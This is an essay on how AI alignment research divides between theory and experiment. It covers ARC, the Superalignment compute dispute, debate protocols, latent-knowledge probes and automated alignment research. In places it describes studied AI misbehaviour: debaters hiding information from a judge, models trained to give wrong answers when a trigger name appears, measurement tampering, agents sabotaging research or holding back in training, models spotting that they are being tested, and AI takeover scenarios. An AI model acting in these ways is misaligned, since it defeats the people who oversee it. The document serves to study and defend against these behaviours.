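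He also gave some less important reasons. Many of the people he talked with at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also disrupted the company's safety work, which made it seem a good time to change his team's management, though he admitted this might be a rationalization.

Christiano also valued experiments. He wrote that he had stayed at OpenAI so long largely to get an applied alignment team started. He thought alignment might fail simply because people did a poor job under pressure, and that teams with practice on the best current models could prevent this. If the problem needed big new ideas, the same teams would have to test and adopt them. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do that work.

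Access can't explain this move, because Christiano gave up access to do theory. His doubts about amplification also dated from his time at the company. He made a similar move in 2026, when he went back to running ARC after working at the US AI Safety Institute, where he tested frontier models with a focus on what NIST called "capabilities of national security concern." He explained that he considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if more conventional methods failed, and that safety researchers were undervaluing such work.

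Christiano took his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is an oversight role, for a different reason. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly. He sits on the committee that oversees safety at the company, and the Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

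ARC's research has needed little computing power for most of its history. Its researchers have not fully understood a trained network with 432 parameters, which is small enough to train on an ordinary laptop. More computing power would not have helped them understand it, at least before AI systems could help with the mathematics.

ARC also started an experimental group, ARC Evals, so working at a theory-minded nonprofit did not stop people from running tests. The group later became a separate organization, METR. Christiano served on METR's board and as a technical advisor, though METR now lists him as no longer affiliated. The separation left ARC concentrating on theory, as selection would produce, but it could have happened for ordinary organizational reasons.

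### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team had the opposite problem. It was an experimental team that had trouble getting chips, even though the company had a great many.

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, told Filan that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the 20% applied to all the compute OpenAI already had or had ordered. He said the share was large enough to show that the company was serious, while a much larger one might have left too little for training new models. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined.

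The team needed compute because its strategy was to "turn compute into alignment." For example, it could have a model write many critiques of an answer and keep the best one, or use AI to study the inside of other models. If the team built an automated alignment researcher, it could run many copies. Only an organization with a lot of chips would find such a plan attractive, so access to compute probably influenced which experiments the team chose.

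Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Six people familiar with the team's work said it received nothing close to 20 percent. It got its share through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the six said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips it had secured could do 100 units of work a year. Over four years, the team would get 80 units if OpenAI meant 20 percent each year, but only 20 units if it meant 5 percent each year. OpenAI could also have given the team 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

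On that last schedule, OpenAI would have owed the team very little by May 2024, when it closed the team after ten months. This is a weak defense, because a company that planned to catch up later had little reason to keep refusing the requests of a team so far below its share, and closing the team ended any chance of it receiving the rest.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other that month. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." He also wanted more influence over the company's work. Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that disagreements over resources and influence had pushed Leike to a "breaking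 point."

Five sources told Kahn that the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said that the team had been short of chips from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its share. In this case, the team's access to chips depended on internal politics as well as on how many the company owned.

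The shortage limited the team's experiments, and one source said it held back the more ambitious ideas. But Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic and continued the same kind of work rather than turning to theory. This is what selection predicts, although he had an advantage that many researchers lack, since another company with large models wanted to hire him. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

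OpenAI presented the closure as a reorganization. Goldman (2024) described it as folding the team into broader research efforts, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported that the company did not want to keep the researchers isolated. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward." Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would test models under development much more and put less effort into theoretical ways to make future models safe.

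The dispute over Superalignment's compute was more about whether to devote scarce chips to problems that current products did not yet have than about theory versus experiment. Superalignment was itself an experimental team, and its best-known result was the weak-to-strong study.

### What companies pay for

There is better direct evidence for product pressure than for access, because people who ran safety teams have described it. Leike told Filan that OpenAI's alignment team used to have one part that worked on aligning the company's most capable models and another that worked on problems that did not exist yet. After ChatGPT became a major product, the work on current models moved to other teams and came to involve probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. The part working on future problems became Superalignment, which had about 20 people.

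Leike also said companies had a reason to fund alignment research, because that kind of research had produced RLHF, which made models much more valuable commercially. If companies were the main funders, he said, it was natural for the research to happen inside them.

Shah described similar pressure at Google DeepMind in his interview with Wiblin. His team's needs had shifted from machine-learning research toward software engineering because it was difficult to get safety features into Gemini. He advised outsiders to treat an AI company as "apathetic", meaning that it cares about safety but can make only a few changes at a time. They should spell out exactly what change they propose and show that it won't harm anything else the company needs. An engineer with test results on a current model can do this far more easily than someone with a theorem about ideal debaters.

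Even so, product pressure explains the size of the practical teams better than it explains the methods of the others. Shah pointed out that DeepMind had funded a safety team for years without needing one. Leike said Superalignment could accept safety methods that made an automated alignment researcher less capable, because it would not have to compete with other companies' products.

Leike also had his own reasons for favoring experiments. RLHF had worked much better than he expected, and researchers could now measure progress on several alignment problems and improve their methods step by step. He estimated an 85 percent chance that some version of his plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60 percent a year earlier. His reasons, like Christiano's case for failure stories, concern how to make progress and would apply at any employer.

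But Leike formed that view while working with models at DeepMind and OpenAI, which may have influenced it. Christiano had noticed a similar pattern in 2021. People with a more experimental bent tended to be more optimistic about how much of a model's work people can verify, how alien its knowledge will be, and whether developers can handle problems as they arise. Christiano himself gave even odds that someone could develop an alignment algorithm that looked on paper as if it should just work. He thought most people around him considered this unlikely, though they were happy for him to try.

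Optimists may be more likely to choose experimental jobs, or experimental jobs may make people optimistic. Only the first would be selection, and telling them apart would require a record of people's views before and after they changed jobs. Christiano's and Leike's job changes support selection fairly well, but the claim that selection sorted the whole field is an inference from a few prominent people.

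### Theory inside companies, experiments outside

Plenty of research does not fit the simple explanation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved their theorem about debate at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's theorists helped develop prover-estimator debate, and its MONA study included a proof as well as experiments. In 2023 Leike told Filan that there was room for much more theory, particularly in scalable oversight. He complained that little of the existing theory addressed the methods that experimenters were excited about. Theorists often found a problem too hard to prove anything meaningful about, or needed assumptions that do not hold in practice.

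Researchers outside the companies have also run influential experiments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran their human debates at New York University. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. His team had always planned to monitor its models, but it took from Redwood a clearer distinction between trusted and untrusted models and a way to test how well a monitoring scheme works.

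Some experiments are also cheap. Anthropic's April 2026 study with Claude agents cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. Anthropic chose small models that anyone can download, partly to make experiments fast, and published the code and data. ARC paid out about 15 times as much in prizes for its ELK contest four years earlier.

The $18,000 does not include the researchers' pay, and no agents could have done this work in 2021. But by 2026 a small nonprofit could afford such a study. It could not have run the follow-up test on Claude Sonnet 4, because that test used Anthropic's production training system. Outsiders can therefore develop and compare methods on small models, but they often need a company's help to find out whether the results carry over to the models people use.

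### Access in 2026

Companies have begun to give some outsiders more of this help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. METR, which began inside ARC, now has a kind of access that once required a job at the company, though OpenAI chose the participants for this first phase.

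Public funding can also make researchers' methods depend less on who employs them. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives outside researchers grants and computing resources for both mathematical work and experiments. But some projects also need unreleased models, which only the companies that developed them can provide.

Theorists now have reason to want those models too. AI systems can increasingly do parts of ARC's technical work, and an internal OpenAI model has already refuted one of its conjectures. In 2026 ARC advertised for an "automation lead" to build tools for its researchers, make their use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. It also planned to recruit more researchers within months and expected to grow rapidly. A lack of compute could now slow ARC's theoretical work, although it did not push Christiano into theory in 2021.

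## Where have theory and experiment met again since 2023?

Much of the recent theory of oversight starts from a problem found in an experiment. When Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, they encountered the obfuscated argument, a flawed argument split into so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. The 2018 theorem about debate didn't solve this problem, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Theorists then looked for rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power would still win.

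### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, proposed such rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In a doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her complete reasoning, Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose Alice is an AI that drafts a contract of 10,000 sentences and justifies each one. Bob disputes sentence 7,312, and the judge, a lawyer, reads only that sentence and its justification. If Alice is honest, Bob has no false step to name. If she is not, an honest Bob can find a false step by checking each one. The lawyer's work does not grow with the length of the contract, and the honest side wins even against an opponent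 with unlimited computing power.

People's judgments vary, so a second version has Alice predict them. In the paper's example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning and estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem uses a number K that limits how much errors in individual judgments can be magnified in the final answer. The number of human judgments the judge needs is proportional to K².

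These rules prevent obfuscation by making Alice write everything down, so they work only for arguments that a person could in principle check in full. Barnes and Christiano had worried most about knowledge that would take an impossibly long argument to justify.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a different gap, which lets Alice convey information about an unrelated question while the verdict stays correct. Her estimates only have to be approximately right, so she can shade each one slightly without losing, and over many rounds these small deviations can carry the information. Holland and colleagues suggest having Bob check for deviations that persist across rounds, which narrows the gap but gives the judge more work.

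### Giving each part a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes back to splitting arguments into parts, but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into a few smaller ones.
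3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the smaller questions, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the main question. If his new probabilities conflict with his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average and he loses. If they conflict in the other direction, she loses.
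5. Alice picks one of the smaller questions, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. Once a question is small enough, a person answers it. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

The stakes rise every round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late more than makes up for her earlier losses.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. Both debaters can quickly test that it is not, but finding a factor would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Under the 2018 rules, Bob has to guess which one, with a one in ten chance of being right.

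Under the new rules, Bob says that one of the ten claims is false and that he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. This agrees with his view that the number is not prime, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. If she then picks a range and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor is.

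### The theorem and its stability condition

The theorem requires arguments that are not too sensitive to errors in any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. The majority disappears only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If 15 chosen at random were wrong, each of the 60 would have a 25 percent chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4. For a proof with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because one false step is enough to break the proof, and if that step is chosen at random, each step has a 10 percent chance of being false.

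The theorem has two parts, in which d is the number of times Alice splits a question:

- **Honest Alice.** If she answers correctly, can answer every smaller question and has a ρ-stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Dishonest Alice.** For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. He can make η as small as he likes by using more computation.

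Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. With three splits, developers need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful training signal from arguments as stable as the drug example, compared with 10³ = 1,000 for the ten-step proofs.

If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can beat her even when she is right. The rules then fail to confirm a true answer, but they still do not reward a false one.

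The second part is weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him. The limit on his computation also grows about eightfold with each extra part of the argument, and for ten parts it includes a factor of about a billion. Three researchers found and fixed an error in the 2025 version's definition of stability, and they are now coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

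Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. Barnes wrote that the protocol does not solve the original examples, where the problem was to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, because it rejects both if they are unstable. Irving agreed and added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He also explained that Bob has to know what Alice knows, because if Alice is a stronger model, she may make arguments Bob can't defend against.

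*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either dispute one part or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. For example, Alice might falsely claim that most of 99 papers support her. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those do not, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by disputing one at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive.

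Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does, while the earlier theorem holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgment as a black box. This formalizes Barnes and Christiano's 2020 conclusion that people should trust an argument only if random checks would expose its errors. To handle more delicate arguments, theorists will have to make assumptions about how people judge, and experiments with people could show which assumptions are reasonable.

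### A safety case with blanks in it

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote one at the UK AI Security Institute for an imagined AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works in an offline data center for, say, 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data center. The case rests on four claims:

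| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that affordable good debaters exist, and signs that more training brings little gain | The agent might avoid winning strategies so that training does not reinforce them |
| An agent that debates well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules, and trial debates with people | Judges may share biases, and real arguments may be unstable |
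| The agent stays honest in use | Continued debate training on its everyday work | The company has to show that it retrains often enough |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Limits on the agent's access, and repeated debates about its final paper | Statements that are harmless one by one could mislead people together |

Buhl and colleagues left the entry for evidence on stability blank in their sketch, and they did not think anyone could yet make a strong case this way. The sketch is still useful because it shows which parts a proof could settle and which need measurements. For example, a theorem about honest debaters does not help if the agent is holding back. One idea in the sketch for detecting this is to use ARC's heuristic explanations, which do not yet exist for models of this kind.

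*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that researchers in this field tend to write safety cases to justify systems they have already built, while established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it specifies how to train the agent both before and during deployment.

### Testing the new rules

Prover-estimator debate failed its most direct test so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) on reading questions from QuALITY. As the theory recommends, they updated Bob, the estimator, more often than Alice, the prover. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with the smallest model, and Alice barely changed. In a sample debate, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and Bob gave almost all of them a probability near 50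 percent.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just to small models, but their evidence does not establish that. If Alice hardly learned anything, the experiment is weak evidence of what a capable Alice would learn. They also trained Bob on correct answers to the smaller questions instead of the rewards in the theorem, kept the debates short, and did not test obfuscated arguments. They do not consider the result a refutation, but it does show that the right incentives in theory are not enough, which is also the weak point of the proof.

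Kenton and colleagues had more success in August 2026, when debate kept a Gemini model from learning to fool its judge on math problems. They gave Alice and Bob different roles, as in the newer theory, but Bob wrote ordinary critiques without probabilities, and nobody split the problems into parts. The experiment therefore supports debate in general more than it supports the theorem about prover-estimator debate. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for this.

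Other tests suggest that debate's success depends on the judge, which the theorems assume can answer the final small question reliably. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a related difference between people and models. If that finding is right, experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may underestimate how well debate would work with human judges.

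### Looking for what a model knows

On ELK, ARC supplied the problem and others tried it on real models. Collin Burns and colleagues published an influential method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), a year before Burns's weak-to-strong study at OpenAI. They answered each question "yes" in one copy and "no" in another, and recorded the model's internal activity on both. They then trained a probe on this activity to give each copy a probability of being true. Training minimizes

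(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.25, and two of 0.9 score 1.45. The method uses no correct answers, yet on average it was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

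Consistency might not be enough to rule out ARC's human simulator. A person fooled by the SmartVault's camera also has consistent beliefs, so a probe that tracks those beliefs would score just as well as one that tracks the truth. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly, however irrelevant it is. When the researchers added one of two random words to each question, the probe often learned to detect which word was there. Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness with more natural data in 2026, when their probes followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

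Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained probes using labels from cases that people can check. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), they first trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts with "Alice", where the models answered correctly, and tested them on prompts with "Bob". The best type of probe closed 89 percent of the gap between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75 percent when the new questions were also harder. The models evidently still represented the right answers internally when they gave wrong ones.

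This supports the hope that an honest reporter may be easy to train. But the researchers planted the errors with a little extra training, on questions whose answers they knew. A model that has learned something no person knows may store it differently.

Redwood Research built a closer imitation of the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which has four sets of texts, each with several measurements of whether something happened. The measurements can all be positive because it did happen or because something tampered with them, and a detector has to tell these cases apart without labels for the tampering. Several methods beat simple baselines on most sets but still made many mistakes.

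Mallen's team had also caught most of the quirky models' false answers by looking for unusual internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this idea more widely, using many measures of how far a model's activity departs from its activity in training. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought the technique might be good enough when the stakes are low, but not when they are high.

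These experiments share a name with ARC's proposal but test something simpler. ARC's method needs an explanation of why the model did well in training, while EleutherAI's detectors only flag statistically unusual activity, so they could flag an honest answer to an unfamiliar question. Their mixed results show how well detection works without explanations, but not whether ARC's version would work.

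### Explaining weak-to-strong gains

On weak-to-strong generalization, OpenAI's experiments came first, and theorists then tried to say by how much a strong model can outperform its supervisor.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) gave one of the simplest answers in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It applies to predicting numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference:

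strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit.

The misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions and the weak labels it trained on. If the weak model's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the strong model's error is at most 6. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The strong model can represent the true answer using what it already knows.
- Averaging any two functions that the strong model could learn gives another function it could learn. This holds if developers retrain only its last, linear layer.
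- Training finds the learnable function closest to the weak labels, with enough data that chance plays no role.

The theorem follows from geometry. The set of functions the strong model can learn contains the truth but not the weak labels. Training finds the point in that set nearest to the weak labels, and that point is always closer to the truth than the weak labels are. The strong model therefore improves on its supervisor by failing to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes.

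In the team's tests, which included predicting properties of molecules, the measured gain was close to the misfit. Developers can calculate the misfit without correct answers, so in principle it could predict gains where nobody can check the work. The theorem also fits OpenAI's finding that gains almost disappeared when the supervisor's answers were easy to copy. A student that copies every label has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain. But OpenAI mostly used yes-or-no questions and retrained whole models, which this theorem does not cover. The first assumption is also hard to check on superhuman tasks, and a student that lacks the right concept may disagree with its supervisor a great deal and still be wrong.

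For questions with a fixed set of answers, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) assumes that the student treats similar examples alike. If the student gets one example wrong, it will also get similar ones wrong, including some that the supervisor labeled correctly. Training discourages these errors because they contradict the supervisor's correct labels.

In the simplest case, there are two possible answers and the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. If the supervisor is wrong on a share α of examples and the student disagrees with it on a share D, the student's true error rate is

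(D − α) / (1 − 2α).

With α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, the student is wrong only 10 percent of the time. If the student has learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes, the formula no longer holds. Low disagreement could then mean that both are wrong together, which is the case that worries ARC.

Other work gets closer to practical prediction. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a measure from the weak and strong models' internal activity, without using correct answers, and reports that it predicted trends across dozens of language models. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a small network that first corrects its supervisor's labels and can then get worse with too much training, as OpenAI's student models did. These results account for patterns that experimenters had already seen, but developers cannot yet use them to predict how much a new model will gain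 from human labels on work that nobody can check.

### What each side still does alone

ARC has used little of this work in its main program. It still seeks estimates that do not depend on sampling, whereas even a probe that passes every test on quirky models is not guaranteed to work on the next model. The debate theorems come closer to ARC's standard because they cover every strategy a dishonest debater might use. But they assume that training finds good debaters, and for now only experiments can show whether it does.

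The companies still choose methods mainly by measured gains rather than theory. OpenAI used the confidence loss because it raised scores, before the theorems existed. Google DeepMind limited the length of Bob's critiques because he had won almost every debate without a limit.

Theory and experiment are closest in work on debate, partly because some of the same people do both. Brown-Cohen, for example, worked on all three sets of debate rules and on the Gemini experiment. No one has yet run the experiment that would test the newer theory most directly. Researchers would use capable models, plant flaws that neither debater can find, and check whether Bob learns to give low enough probabilities to win. Guan and Hou recommend working up to this in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the final small questions get reliable answers, then check that Alice splits questions sensibly, and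 only then train Bob, at first on his own.

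## How should effort be divided between theory and experiment?

Nearly all researchers in this field want both theory and experiments, but they disagree about the proportions. Their views depend mostly on how hard they expect alignment to be and how soon they expect AI to do alignment research.

### Reasons to do both

In 2021 Christiano wanted theory and experiment to proceed in parallel, since he gave only even odds of a big theoretical insight. Even a successful theory would leave questions that only experiments can answer. In *My research methodology*, he noted that a safe method might cost 1.01 times as much as ordinary training or 101 times as much, and someone would have to measure which. He also thought experiments might turn up facts nobody had thought to look for, including some that make alignment easier. He did not favor an even budget split, though, because he expected applied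 work to cost far more than theory.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from 2023, argued for a portfolio of research covering scenarios from easy to very hard, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, developers mostly need to apply existing methods well. If it is very hard, those methods fail, and useful research either finds a different method or shows in time that nobody has one. But Anthropic also called its approach "empirically-driven", and the directions it listed, such as scaling supervision and studying how models generalize, are mostly experimental.

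### Christiano's 2026 odds

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, he argued for a small bet on theory. He guessed that there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. By "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

He had also come to think that the large majority of alignment research should build scientific understanding, which he felt he had underrated ten years earlier. He thought only "a bit of effort" should go to the most promising new methods. Understanding how models generalize takes both theory and experiment, so this is not quite a split between the two. But ARC's plan to explain models from their weights is one of the new methods that would get the smaller share.

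Christiano gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including some smaller benefits, he thought its work over the next few years might cut the total risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which is a 1 in 250 chance of preventing a takeover.

If success at ARC removed all the risk, and nobody else could have achieved it, a 10 percent chance of success would be worth 2 points. Christiano's figure is a fifth of that. He expected success to cut the risk by a lot, but not to zero, and others might do some of the same work later if ARC did not. Suppose success would halve the risk, and 40 percent of the chance of success depends on ARC doing the work now (both figures are invented). The benefit is then

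0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 points = 0.4 points.

This is a large benefit for one small organization. If 35 independent projects each removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, as Christiano expects of ARC, together they would cut it from 20 percent to about 10. But the projects would have to fail for different reasons. A second organization with ARC's plan would add much less, because both would fail if nobody can find explanations of trained networks automatically. Christiano's estimate is therefore a better argument for several different small projects than for moving half the field to ARC's agenda.

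He also thought that if ARC's approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Finding out that early would limit the time lost, because ARC's researchers could move on to other work.

### Methods that fail together

Christiano wants a different kind of approach because the existing methods may all fail at once. Many researchers study how training shapes a model's behavior in new situations, hoping to find training setups that produce trustworthy models. All of that work could fail if capable models end up doing whatever training rewards under every setup. Others build monitoring and control systems, which stop working once people cannot recognize a harmful action even when an AI points it out. Better ways to detect misalignment would reveal the problem, but developers might have no good response except to slow down.

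To see how much this matters, suppose developers have three methods, each with a 25 percent chance of failing. Someone proposes a backup that has a 10 percent chance of working, whether or not the others fail.

| | The three methods fail independently | The three methods fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nothing works, without the backup | 1.6% | 25% |
| Chance that nothing works, with the backup | 1.4% | 22.5% |
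| Benefit of the backup | 0.16 points | 2.5 points |

The backup is worth 16 times more if the other methods fail together than if they fail independently. In that case, a fourth method that shared their weakness would be worth nothing. Christiano thinks ARC's approach is a real backup because it would probably work even if training reliably produced models that only pursue reward.

Even without a working method, people might keep control by agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems. A takeover could also happen if a company badly applied existing methods that were good enough in principle. Christiano considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He estimates a 70 to 80 percent chance that existing methods turn out to be good enough, in which case better experiments and engineering would do the most good.

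One reader of Christiano's announcement thought this was far too optimistic. The reader saw no current technique with a chance of scaling much further, and pointed out that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates across companies' models, although the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do now. The value of a backup depends heavily on who is right. If the three methods in the table had a 75 percent chance of failing together, the backup would be worth 7.5 points.

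### Is it enough to buy time?

Another option is to concentrate on existing methods and develop new ones only if those fail, which would probably require delaying AI development. Christiano doubts that people would use that time well. He expects the delay to last months or years rather than decades, and probably less than four years even after dramatic evidence of danger. He thinks immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. AI would speed up some work, but its strategic and conceptual research might still be "slop", and people might need a long time to understand an AI's solution well enough to trust it.

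He also doubts that watching methods fail would suggest how to replace them. A model that hacks a company to get a reward and a model that tries to take over a government may be doing the same thing at different levels of ability. Researchers have already seen the milder version, so he thinks they can start on the problem now. He cites his own 2016 description of what powerful AI might look like as evidence that such advance work can stay relevant, since he considers it a good description of AI in 2026.

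The same decade is also a reason for caution, because Christiano and others had that description to work from and still have no method that meets his worst-case standard. Starting early gives theorists more attempts, but ten years may not be enough.

### Leaving the rest to an automated researcher

Leike's plan would make much of this preparation unnecessary. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argued that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model can then work out how to align superintelligence.

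He gave two reasons to think this is much easier. Alignment researchers can read and understand what such a model does, because it works in their own field. And if people can solve the problem, a model with human-level ability should be able to as well.

Leike's other evidence came from daily work at Anthropic. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code there, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

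Models might still lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike replied that researchers spend very little of their time on such decisions. If they spend 5 percent (an invented figure) and AI does everything else almost instantly, they can do up to 20 times as much research. He also suggested training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times.

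On this plan, the best use of effort now is to make the next few models trustworthy and develop research tasks with measurable results, because more capable researchers will soon be available to work on the harder theory. Anthropic's experiments with Claude agents in April and August 2026 followed this approach.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could end in disaster even if the AIs doing the research never try to sabotage it. Their main concern is the decision, at the end of the research, about whether the next model is safe to use.

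Nobody can directly check whether a new model would do harm if it had a real chance, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model that chance. Researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much the results reveal about the new model. People often make these judgments badly. If developers train AI on human judgments, it will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will be the ones people tend to miss.

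Some of these mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an AI researcher saves a test for scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under study could infer from the name that it is being tested. A reviewer might notice this file name, but models can also pick up much subtler clues.

Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find a new model safe but share an assumption that might be false. To use invented numbers, suppose the model has a 20 percent chance of scheming, and each study always finds a safe model safe but also finds a scheming model safe half the time.

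- If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. After ten good results, the chance that the model is scheming is about 0.02 percent.
- If all ten depend on the same assumption, they pass or fail together, and a scheming model passes all of them half the time. The chance that it is scheming is then about 11 percent.

Someone who treated the related studies as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 400. AI may make this error more common because copies of one model share the same training and can produce far more papers than reviewers can read carefully.

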